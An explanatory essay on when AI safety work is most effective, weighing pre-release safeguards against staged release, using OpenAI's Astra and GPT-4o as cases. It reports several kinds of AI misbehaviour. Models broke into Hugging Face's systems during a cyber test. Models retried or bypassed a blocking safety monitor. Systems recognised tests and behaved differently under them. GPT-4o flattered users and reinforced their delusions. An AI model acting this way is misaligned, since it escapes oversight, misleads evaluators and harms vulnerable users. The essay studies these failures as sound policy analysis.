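# Making AI systems safe before release: the case for early safety work and the limits of its influence

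## What happens between the first training run and release?

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Some of that work happens while a company is designing and training a system, and some after people have begun to use it. Release, when a developer first makes a model available to customers or the public, separates the two stages. In laws, the term is often "deployment" or "placing on the market."

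Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code and increasingly operate other software. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because the company described the weeks before release in some detail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The research phase includes several stages, and the resources needed to make a change vary greatly between them.

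### Data, design and pretraining

Development starts with choices about which text, code and images to collect, what to leave out, how large to make the model and how to arrange its parts. The company's researchers and managers make these choices and publish little about them. Even a system card, the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, may give few details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long chapters on testing but only three short paragraphs on data and training, which reveal little except that OpenAI filtered the data, partly to reduce personal information. Greg Brockman, the company's president, would not discuss the model's size or architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, or say whether Astra used a new pretraining run.

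Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. One pretrained model can serve as the base for several products, so a new release does not always mean a new pretraining run. Brockman called the earlier GPT-5.5 "a new base, as a new pre-train", according to *GPT 6*, a compilation of quotations and press reports. Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of the company's main Texas data centre, which serves many runs, at $31.2 billion, with 824 megawatts of power for the computers alone. OpenAI gives neither a price nor a duration for Astra's own run in the system card.

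A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm, whether it is built into the model's weights or added around the model. The safeguard for this stage is data filtering. Developers can remove documents about, say, weapons development, using keyword lists or classifiers, which are smaller programs that sort text into categories. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey by the industry body Frontier Model Forum of its member developers' practices, gives two reasons why filtering falls short. Papers on pathogens that could help an attacker also help people develop vaccines, and a model may work out dangerous knowledge by combining documents that are harmless individually. OpenAI reports that it adjusted the composition of Astra's pretraining data to improve the model's behaviour, but does not describe the adjustment.

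A developer that regrets its choice of data after pretraining can train again from the start, at roughly the original cost, or try to remove the unwanted knowledge from the finished weights. Removing it, known as "unlearning", is much cheaper, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that a modest amount of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) may undo it. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model.

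### Post-training

Post-training covers the later stages of training, which teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, reason, refuse some requests and act as an agent, carrying out tasks of many steps with software tools. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training used to be comparatively small. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) dates post-training's growth into a critical and resource-intensive phase to late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared.

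At this stage, the developer decides what counts as good behaviour and who or what grades it. OpenAI writes its intentions in the Model Spec and trains its models on many examples of how the principles apply. For Astra, it also included its rules for users under 18 in post-training and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they appeared in training tasks. Safeguards like these become part of the model's weights, so they are present wherever the model is used.

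OpenAI interrupted this stage in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while working on a cybersecurity test. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while its engineers isolated the training environments more strictly and extended the monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the extra monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, for as long as the monitors run. Experts estimated that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the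 hold did not delay the September release.

### Evaluation and the decision to release

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Astra's system card describes one set in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where a second model can block commands it judges unsafe. Each test begins just after such a block. The model under test may stop or look for a safer route, but it fails if it retries nearly the same command or bypasses the second model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, failed in 5% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying, while Astra never failed. OpenAI's staff built the test after Astra's training had ended, so the model could not have practised on it.

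Outside groups also test models, usually late and briefly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own simulations, and the firm Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version.

How a company responds to the results depends largely on its safety framework, the published rules for which safeguards each dangerous capability requires and when work or release must stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal committee of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

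On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It slowed the model's development and release and informed the US administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September the company had confirmed the rating. In expert-led tests the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also gives the company's reasons for going ahead anyway. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse more firmly and added monitors that can halt a task in progress. When testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning. Such late safeguards also burden customers, since OpenAI says the monitors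 will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

### Internal use

Developers usually use a model themselves before anyone else can, for example to write code or do research. This is called internal use, whether or not the model is later released. It overlaps with evaluation and sometimes with training. Brockman described OpenAI's staff using Astra to find and repair weaknesses in the company's own systems.

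A model can cause harm before any customer uses it. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a requirement that the model pass a set of alignment evaluations (tests of whether it behaves as intended) before internal use could begin. Astra then spent a first period under restrictions before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the weights, and its monitors page staff who can stop the work. Any job that did not meet the new rules had to wait.

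Internal use also produces evidence. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of each in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's as seriously misaligned, meaning that a reasonable user would not have expected the action and would strongly object to it. The company cautions that these figures are a better guide to risk inside OpenAI than among customers, whose tasks differ. Internal use still shaped the release, because the system that now monitors customers' use of Astra is a version of the one OpenAI built for its own employees.

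### Release as a series of steps

OpenAI released Astra in stages. Some customers had tried it beforehand, including the legal software company Harvey, whose head of applied research supplied a testimonial for the launch. On 3 September OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations, and said that paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers would get access within days. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a price for programmers of $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens. For business customers, Astra was off by default until an administrator enabled it.

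OpenAI put tighter rules on Astra's most dangerous abilities. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with a wider programme for defenders to come later. Anthropic had done something similar in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. It later released two products together, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a restricted group. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes them as the same underlying model. They differ in the safeguards around it. A developer can therefore quickly tighten or loosen the limits on who may do what with a model, without changing its weights. OpenAI announced at launch that it would loosen some of Astra's restrictions within weeks.

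Later updates range from trivial changes to ones that take a great deal of work. Among the easiest are edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Before Fable 5 came out, testers found that it handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic reports in the system card that edits to the system prompt largely dealt with the problem, and that it was working on a fix in training for future releases. A fix in training takes longer than rewriting a prompt because it requires a new round of training, after which the new model must be evaluated.

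### Hosted and open-weight models

Almost everything in the last few paragraphs assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. Astra is a hosted model, which means it runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can change or withdraw it. For example, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the system card.

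An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so people can keep running the old version even if the developer releases a corrected one. Classifiers, monitors and account checks run on the developer's computers and are not included in the download. Refusals and gaps in knowledge are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them away. This is why Goemans and colleagues describe open-weight models as less amenable to mitigation. For these models, the staged release described above is in effect a single decision about whether to publish.

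### How quickly one model follows another

In 2026, OpenAI's work on successive models overlapped. When it restarted its big reinforcement learning run on 28 August to train Astra's successors, Astra itself was still six days from release. OpenAI added two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card on 22 September, 19 days after the launch, and an always-on agent built on Astra a week later. By the dates on OpenAI's *Safety* news page, GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model in the field where Astra had needed extra safeguards, followed on 5 November, nine weeks after Astra.

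Anthropic released models at a similar pace. After Mythos Preview in April, its customers had Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 by the middle of June, and by 3 September OpenAI was comparing Astra with two more, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong started going through the two models' 319-page system card under the heading "Another Week Another Giant System Card".

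## Why might safety work achieve more before release than after?

Retraining a model from scratch costs far more than editing its system prompt, and nobody can recall published weights. Safety work may therefore achieve more before release than after. The argument rests on four claims, for which the evidence is uneven: some harms are permanent; design choices become expensive to reverse once users, products and revenue depend on them; the public bears risks it never accepted; and a developer has most reason to listen to warnings before it has shipped anything.

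### Harm that a repair cannot undo

Correcting a fault in a hosted model prevents further harm but does nothing for people the fault has already hurt. *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (2024), a white paper by the Computing Community Consortium, makes this point about computing in general. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give a rough formula for risk: hazard × exposure × vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. After most accidents, that ability is considerable because people can treat the injured and rebuild. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that if people lost control of a very capable AI system, the ability to cope might be zero, and the risk would then have no upper limit.

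Harm can also spread faster than anyone can respond. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated stock-trading tool. If regulators wait for full information, intervening may no longer work by the time they have it.

Safety work achieves more before release than after, but only for some faults. If a hosted model refuses too many harmless medical questions, most of the harm ends when the developer corrects it. The same fault in an open-weight model lasts as long as people run the old copies.

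### What it costs to change course

Engineers have long believed that a fault costs more to fix the later they find it. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. That report was about buying aircraft, and there is good evidence that finding faults late is expensive in hardware. *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development* (Tan, Otto and Wood, 2017) traced design faults through drone projects at a large aerospace company. The engineers later revised more than half of their concept-phase decisions, and rework cost over ten times as much if they found the problem late. Tan and colleagues also collected well-known failures from elsewhere, including the Airbus A380, where teams had used different versions of their design software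 and found the resulting wiring fault only in final assembly. They estimate that this fault accounted for 18.5% of the programme's total cost.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in the effort of fixing an issue as it got older. They traced nearly every citation for the old rule that delay makes fixes harder to a single 1981 book and related work, with data from the days of punch cards. They suggest that modern tools make it much easier to change existing code. However, all 171 projects used the same development method, which the employer of two of the authors promotes, and the test counted a delay as harmful only if it made an issue very much harder to fix. They also report that workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM put the cost of fixing a fault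 after delivery at 137 and 117 times the early cost in large projects, although neither company supplied data that others could check.

Some parts of an AI system are harder to change after release than others. A developer can change a system prompt or a classifier about as easily as ordinary software, but replacing pretraining data may mean rebuilding the model. The case for early safety work is therefore strong for the choices a developer makes first and fairly weak for safeguards placed around the finished model.

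Dependence on a flawed design is a separate problem from the work of repairing it. The designers of MS-DOS, the operating system of early personal computers, built it for a single user on an isolated machine. The Computing Community Consortium's white paper uses it to show how a design can outlast the conditions it suited, and warns that a system whose makers only patch known weaknesses will remain open to new ones. Rapid replacement of AI models reduces this kind of dependence, because a customer who moves to a new model every few months is not tied to any one of them. But successive models may share a pretraining run, and customers' products may rely on behaviors common to all of them, so a poor early choice can persist after the model in which it first appeared is replaced.

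### Who bears the risk

AI can harm people who have never used it, such as the customers of a bank attacked with its help. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson describes this as the usual pattern with innovation, where benefits tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that firms adopt a risky new technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it does to others. In their model, society does best to adopt the technology gradually while learning about its risks. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

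This is a good reason for people outside the company to have a say, but it does not settle when they should have it. A firm that knew it would have to pay in full for any later damage would already have a motive to prevent it. There is still a case for acting early when the firm could not be made to pay in full, for instance because the damage exceeds what it owns or because nobody can trace the damage to a particular model. The argument from unaccepted risk therefore depends heavily on the argument from permanent harm.

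Delay also deprives the public of the technology's benefits in the meantime. Gans (2024) argues that if regulators learn about harms mainly by watching AI in use, slowing its adoption also slows the learning. That generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it. Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman largely about how people discover harms, and neither model can settle that question.

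### When a developer will listen

Before release, a company has no customers who would miss a feature and no revenue from the product to protect. After release, as Parson observes, groups with an interest in a technology's survival form and resist controls.

This is the weakest of the four claims, because competitive pressure may be worst just before release. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, recalls that an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that the car would seem overcautious next to competitors' vehicles. Uber was still testing the car at the time.

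Companies often take safety warnings most seriously after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning, for example, came only after the Hugging Face break-in. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that decisive change happens during crises, and conclude that researchers should have safety methods ready before one arrives. On that view, early work is useful partly because developers who may have ignored it at first can turn to it later. A developer clearly has more freedom to act on a warning before release, but it may not be more inclined to do so.

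### The Collingridge dilemma

The case for early safety work assumes that somebody knows what to look for. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people rarely have that knowledge and that ability at the same time.

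The information half of the dilemma concerns the early years. In Collingridge's words, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". In his example, it would have been simple in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. The power half concerns the later years, when the effects are plain but change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Generative AI has at least partly followed this pattern, since many of its risks became apparent only after companies had released it widely (*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, 2026).

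Collingridge thought that trying to predict better was hopeless, and he concentrated on the power half of the dilemma. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, it does little damage in the meantime, and fixing it is also quick and cheap. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, describes his practical recommendations, which include keeping several technical options open, preferring projects with low fixed costs, and building many small units instead of a few very large ones. He distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle.

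By those standards, a training run that needs a data centre costing tens of billions of dollars is a poor choice. Releasing a hosted model in stages is much closer to what Collingridge recommended, and publishing weights is close to the opposite. His remedy also gives early safety work a purpose besides finding faults, which is to make sure that the developer will be able to notice and correct the ones it misses.

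Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires the foresight Collingridge ruled out. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars. Mistakes are certain to happen, but they may be trivial, in which case the money is wasted. Croy thinks prediction comes in degrees. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars, and for most technologies our foresight falls somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Sollie, in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, likewise argues that Collingridge's problem is not a true dilemma. Nordmann, in *A forensics of wishing*, objects more fundamentally that anyone looking for a solution to the dilemma is already treating the future as something to be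 engineered.

Parson argues from the historical record that the dilemma does not hold in its strictest form, because industrial countries have controlled many technological risks rather well since the 1970s. A new technology often does harm in a familiar way. For example, a novel factory process still emits chemicals whose effects scientists understand. Parson finds that the hard cases are usually those where the way of doing harm is new, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that CFCs, then in wide use, destroy ozone. Parson also counts as hard any technology whose risks depend mainly on what people choose to do with it, or whose boundaries are vague, and lists AI among those with vague boundaries.

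How well developers can anticipate a fault may depend on how familiar it is. They knew that an AI able to find software flaws could help attackers long before any model was good at it, because human hackers were already finding and exploiting such flaws. They had much less evidence for predicting how millions of people would come to confide in chatbots.

### A worked example

A little algebra shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to pay k for an early search for one kind of fault. The fault exists with probability p, and if it exists, the search finds it with probability d. A fault that survives until release does harm h per day for T days and then costs a to repair. A fault found early costs b to repair and does no harm.

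Without the search, the expected loss is p(hT + a). With it, the developer pays k and the expected loss from the fault falls to p[db + (1 − d)(hT + a)]. The search is worthwhile if the saving exceeds its cost:

p·d·(hT + a − b) > k

The numbers below are invented. In every row p is 0.1, b is 1 and k is 2, so the search is worthwhile if the left side of the inequality is greater than 2.

| Invented case | d | h | T | a | Left side | Worthwhile? |
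|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fixes the fault within days | 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.12 | No |
| Fault persists for years | 0.3 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 30 | Yes |
| Fixed within days, but late repair costs ten times as much | 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 0.39 | No |
| Persists for years, but is very hard to foresee | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Fixed within days, but the daily harm is far graver | 0.3 | 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 120 | Yes |

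With the values in the top row, the search breaks even if the fault would last about 67 days. Repair costs matter less than engineers' attention to them suggests. If the fault would last only four days, the search is far from worthwhile even with the tenfold difference in repair costs that Tan and colleagues found for drones. To break even in that case, late repair would have to cost about 64 times as much as early repair, which is less than the Toshiba and IBM figures but far more than Menzies and colleagues found.

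For an open-weight model, T may have no end. It also matters a great deal how reversible the harm is. If a fault kills people in its first four days, fixing it on the fifth does not reduce that loss, which is why the case for searching is so strong in the last row.

Foreseeability matters just as much, because d, the chance that early work finds the fault, multiplies everything else. If that chance is zero, early work isn't worthwhile, however much harm the fault would do. For the fault that persists for years, the chance must be at least 2% for the search to be worthwhile.

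If the search delays release, k in the inequality should also include the benefits that users lose while they wait. If the search produces a method that works on later models too, the developer can spread k across all of them. The largest difficulty, as Croy objected, is that nobody can reliably estimate p and d for a kind of fault that has never occurred.

### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

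People who favour strict checks before release often point to medicine and aviation. A drug company must persuade a regulator that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and each new type of aircraft needs a certificate before it can carry passengers. In both fields, the worst harms are permanent and tests can catch many of the likely faults, so the inequality supports testing before release. Aviation also has a very good safety record. Parson describes decades of declining accidents in a system with precaution built into its equipment, training and routines.

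Certification does not guarantee safety, as the DC-10 airliner showed. US regulators had already certified the aircraft when a cargo door burst open in flight near Windsor, Ontario, in 1972. The crew landed safely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left the repairs to a voluntary programme by the manufacturer, and in 1974 the door of another DC-10 failed near Paris, killing all 346 people on board. When an interviewer later asked the FAA's administrator how he could still consider the door safe, he replied that of course it was safe, since the FAA had certified it.

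Checks before sale had failed to remove the fault. Evidence from use then revealed it, but two years later the regulator had still not made sure that every aircraft was safe, and the certificate had become a reason to discount the evidence. Approval can also go out of date. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on the work of the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that systems in operation tend to drift towards higher risk as pressure to save money wears down their defences. Aviation owes its safety record to continuous monitoring as well as to certificates. Airlines and regulators track small failures closely, and because many aircraft share a standard design, a lesson from one applies to the rest.

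AI developers have less of this knowledge. Parson notes that knowledge of a complex system improves while its design stays stable and declines after each major change, and frontier models change every few months. Developers also have no equivalent of a flight plan, since customers decide what to use the models for.

### Is product safety the wrong model for AI?

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) argues against any policy under which a company builds a system, somebody tests it, and the company either releases it or sends it back for more work. Such a policy assumes that tests can show whether the finished system is safe and that most of the danger begins at release, and Korzekwa rejects both assumptions.

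The objection to testing is that good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. One image-sorting program scored very well because it had learned to tell its two sources of pictures apart by how long they took to load. A simulated robot hand, trained on human approval, learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The researcher Charles Ofria, who was evolving simple digital organisms, tested each mutant in a separate environment so that he could remove any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stop copying themselves there, but carried on as before outside it. Drugs and aircraft parts cannot recognise a test and change their behaviour in response. Korzekwa argues that a capable AI whose goals conflict with those of its developers has an incentive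 to behave well under examination.

The other objection is that a capable enough AI can do harm while its developer is still training and testing it, by getting into other computer systems or manipulating staff. When Korzekwa wrote this in February 2023, the evidence came mostly from small experiments and reasoning about future systems. The Hugging Face break-in has since provided a real example.

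Korzekwa concedes to defenders of checks before release that rules modelled on product safety may be useful alongside others, especially while governments are still learning. Defenders can also reply that much of the criticism applies only to checks on a finished model. If those are unreliable, a developer has more reason to take care over data, training and monitoring, which all come earlier. An imperfect test can also be worth running. In the worked example, early work misses the fault seven times out of ten but is still well worth doing when the fault would otherwise persist for years. This argument holds only if nobody treats a pass as proof of safety. A developer that releases a model because it passed a bad test may be worse off than one that never ran the test and stayed cautious.

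Companies can also run safety checks earlier, as OpenAI did by testing Astra before its own staff could use it. This partly answers the objection about harm before release, but it does little to answer the objection to testing, because a model that can recognise a test can do so at any stage.

The Centre for Future Generations shares both of Korzekwa's worries and concludes that governments should decide, before anyone starts building, which systems are too dangerous to build. Such a rule would avoid the need to outwit a finished model, but it would require lawmakers to predict which designs will be dangerous, at the stage when Collingridge thought prediction was least reliable.

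## What can be fixed after release, and what can be learned only then?

If nobody can reliably foresee a technology's faults, developers may do better to release it in small steps, watch what happens and correct the mistakes. Collingridge's advice on correctable decisions supports this approach, and OpenAI has adopted a version of it as company policy, called "iterative deployment".

### The argument for gradual release

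According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, the company used to expect AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, everything would depend on one moment, and developers should practise for it by treating today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it held back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of models, each somewhat more useful than the last. On this view, developers make the next model safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Releasing each model along the way also gives society time to adapt and brings people the benefits sooner.

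This conclusion follows only if each new model is a small step beyond the last. If a new model is much more dangerous than its predecessor, experience with the predecessor is a poor guide, and the danger may go unnoticed until it causes harm. OpenAI concedes part of this. It regards lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive, and expects that some future models may be too risky for general release. It might then limit them to trusted users, or release only tools the models have built.

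Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the document tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). The objection is serious because OpenAI itself holds that tests before release cannot reveal everything, and a developer that believes this but still waits for proof of danger before withholding a model will release almost anything.

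OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which learning from use seems to have worked. OpenAI had given some employees a model that could work alone for very long periods, and it paused access after they saw the model take unwanted actions that existing evaluations had missed. It turned the incidents into new evaluations and trained the model to keep track of its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole task, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old ones had. The company judged the rest to be of low severity and restored limited access.

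This is good evidence that a fixed set of tests will miss some problems. It is weaker evidence for releasing models to the public, since OpenAI learned all of it from its own employees. But a company cannot learn from a few hundred engineers how hundreds of millions of other people will use a model.

### Does safety depend on the model or on how people use it?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most questions about misuse can't be answered without specifying the setting. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only a reminder that a deadline is close and a request to open the attached file, as thousands of honest emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could keep its model from writing phishing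 emails only by keeping it from writing any emails at all.

Disinformation raises the same problem. Training a model never to write anything false would not stop a propagandist from asking it for an accurate summary of news stories and adding misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy on social media 50 times as much as false information did.

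Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would still have experts try to misuse a model before release, but mainly to warn the people who build those defences what attackers will soon be able to do.

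Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and to models that find unintended ways to score well in training. They also make an exception for material such as sexual images of children, which is harmful however it is used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of their points but rejects any blanket rule about where safety measures should go, because some make sense in the model and others in the system around it.

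The reply seems right, but the setting matters more for some faults than for others. It matters a great deal in judging a polite email about a deadline, and much less in judging a model that looks for ways around its restrictions, because hardly any customer would want that behaviour. Developers can look for that kind of fault before release without knowing who the customers will be.

### Safety work by customers and governments

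Engineers have traditionally judged safety in a particular setting, which for a self-driving car means the road layout, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. Developers of frontier models mostly do "upstream" work that is not tied to a particular application, such as testing whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb.

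Some people conclude that organisations that use AI need their own safety staff. Suppose a hospital uses a model to help decide which emergency patients to treat first. The developer does not know who the patients are, how busy the nurses are, or whether they overrule the model when it is wrong, so somebody at the hospital has to find out. Airlines already have their own safety departments instead of leaving safety to Boeing and Airbus, and in 2011 US banking regulators issued guidance that banks should test and challenge the mathematical models they rely on.

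Such staff can decide where to use a model and watch the results, but they cannot retrain it. They also depend on the developer to tell them when a hosted model changes, which developers have not always done. Small organisations may not be able to afford such staff.

Governments and the public will have to do some of the adapting. In *AI governance challenges part 2*, the Centre for Future Generations argues that generative AI lets small groups with little money run scams and misinformation campaigns on a scale that once required a state or a large organisation. States may therefore need more capacity to enforce the law and rules that make developers liable for harm. Some preparations would be worthwhile even without AI. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of better ventilation in buildings, which protects people from natural viruses as well as any that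 someone might engineer with AI's help.

The burden of adapting to AI often falls on people who don't profit from it, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Because any picture or video might now be artificial, everyone has to be more careful about what they believe, and no legal tool makes developers bear that burden. Gradual release gives society time to adapt only if the steps are far enough apart, and few hospitals or police forces can revise their procedures as often as developers now release models.

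### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users found a fault in GPT-4o that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company published an unusually frank account of it. In late April 2025, an update made the model, then the default in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, not only flattering them but also endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

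OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to post-training. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reinforcement learning reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which can favor agreeable answers because users sometimes prefer them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

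Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before launch felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI weighed the favourable results against the testers' vague unease and decided to release the new version.

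The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night its staff edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so even a brief fault could reach many people.

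Use exposed the fault within days and OpenAI reversed it almost at once, which supporters of gradual release can cite as evidence for their approach. But the company could probably have found the fault earlier. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet nobody had built a test for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec had an entire section against sycophancy.

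The A/B test also complicates the case for gradual release. It was a small release to real users, but its result was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers. A small release helps only if the developer measures something that the fault makes worse.

Some knowledge came only from use. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A simple test for flattery could have been run without knowing this, but the change in use made flattery matter more. A model that agrees with an ill person's paranoid belief may make that person worse, which is more serious than the money wasted when it praises a bad business plan.

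Most of the changes OpenAI then made apply before release. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the launch process. It promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions. In some cases it planned to let volunteers try an update first. It also promised to announce even subtle changes. It had said little about the April update because it expected the effect to be small.

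### Why was GPT-4o so hard to retire?

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in the rollback was still sycophantic, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima, a Greek newspaper, republished in February 2026. OpenAI had trained its updates to GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which users chose between two slightly different answers, so the sycophancy came from more than the one update.

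More serious reports emerged over the following months. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says most involve GPT-4o. By February 2026, a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. Lawsuits contain allegations, and a support group hears from people who have suffered harm, so neither can show how often GPT-4o caused such harm.

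OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested fiercely. That Sunday the chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring the model back, and paying subscribers regained access. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes him as a little surprised by how attached people were to particular models. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

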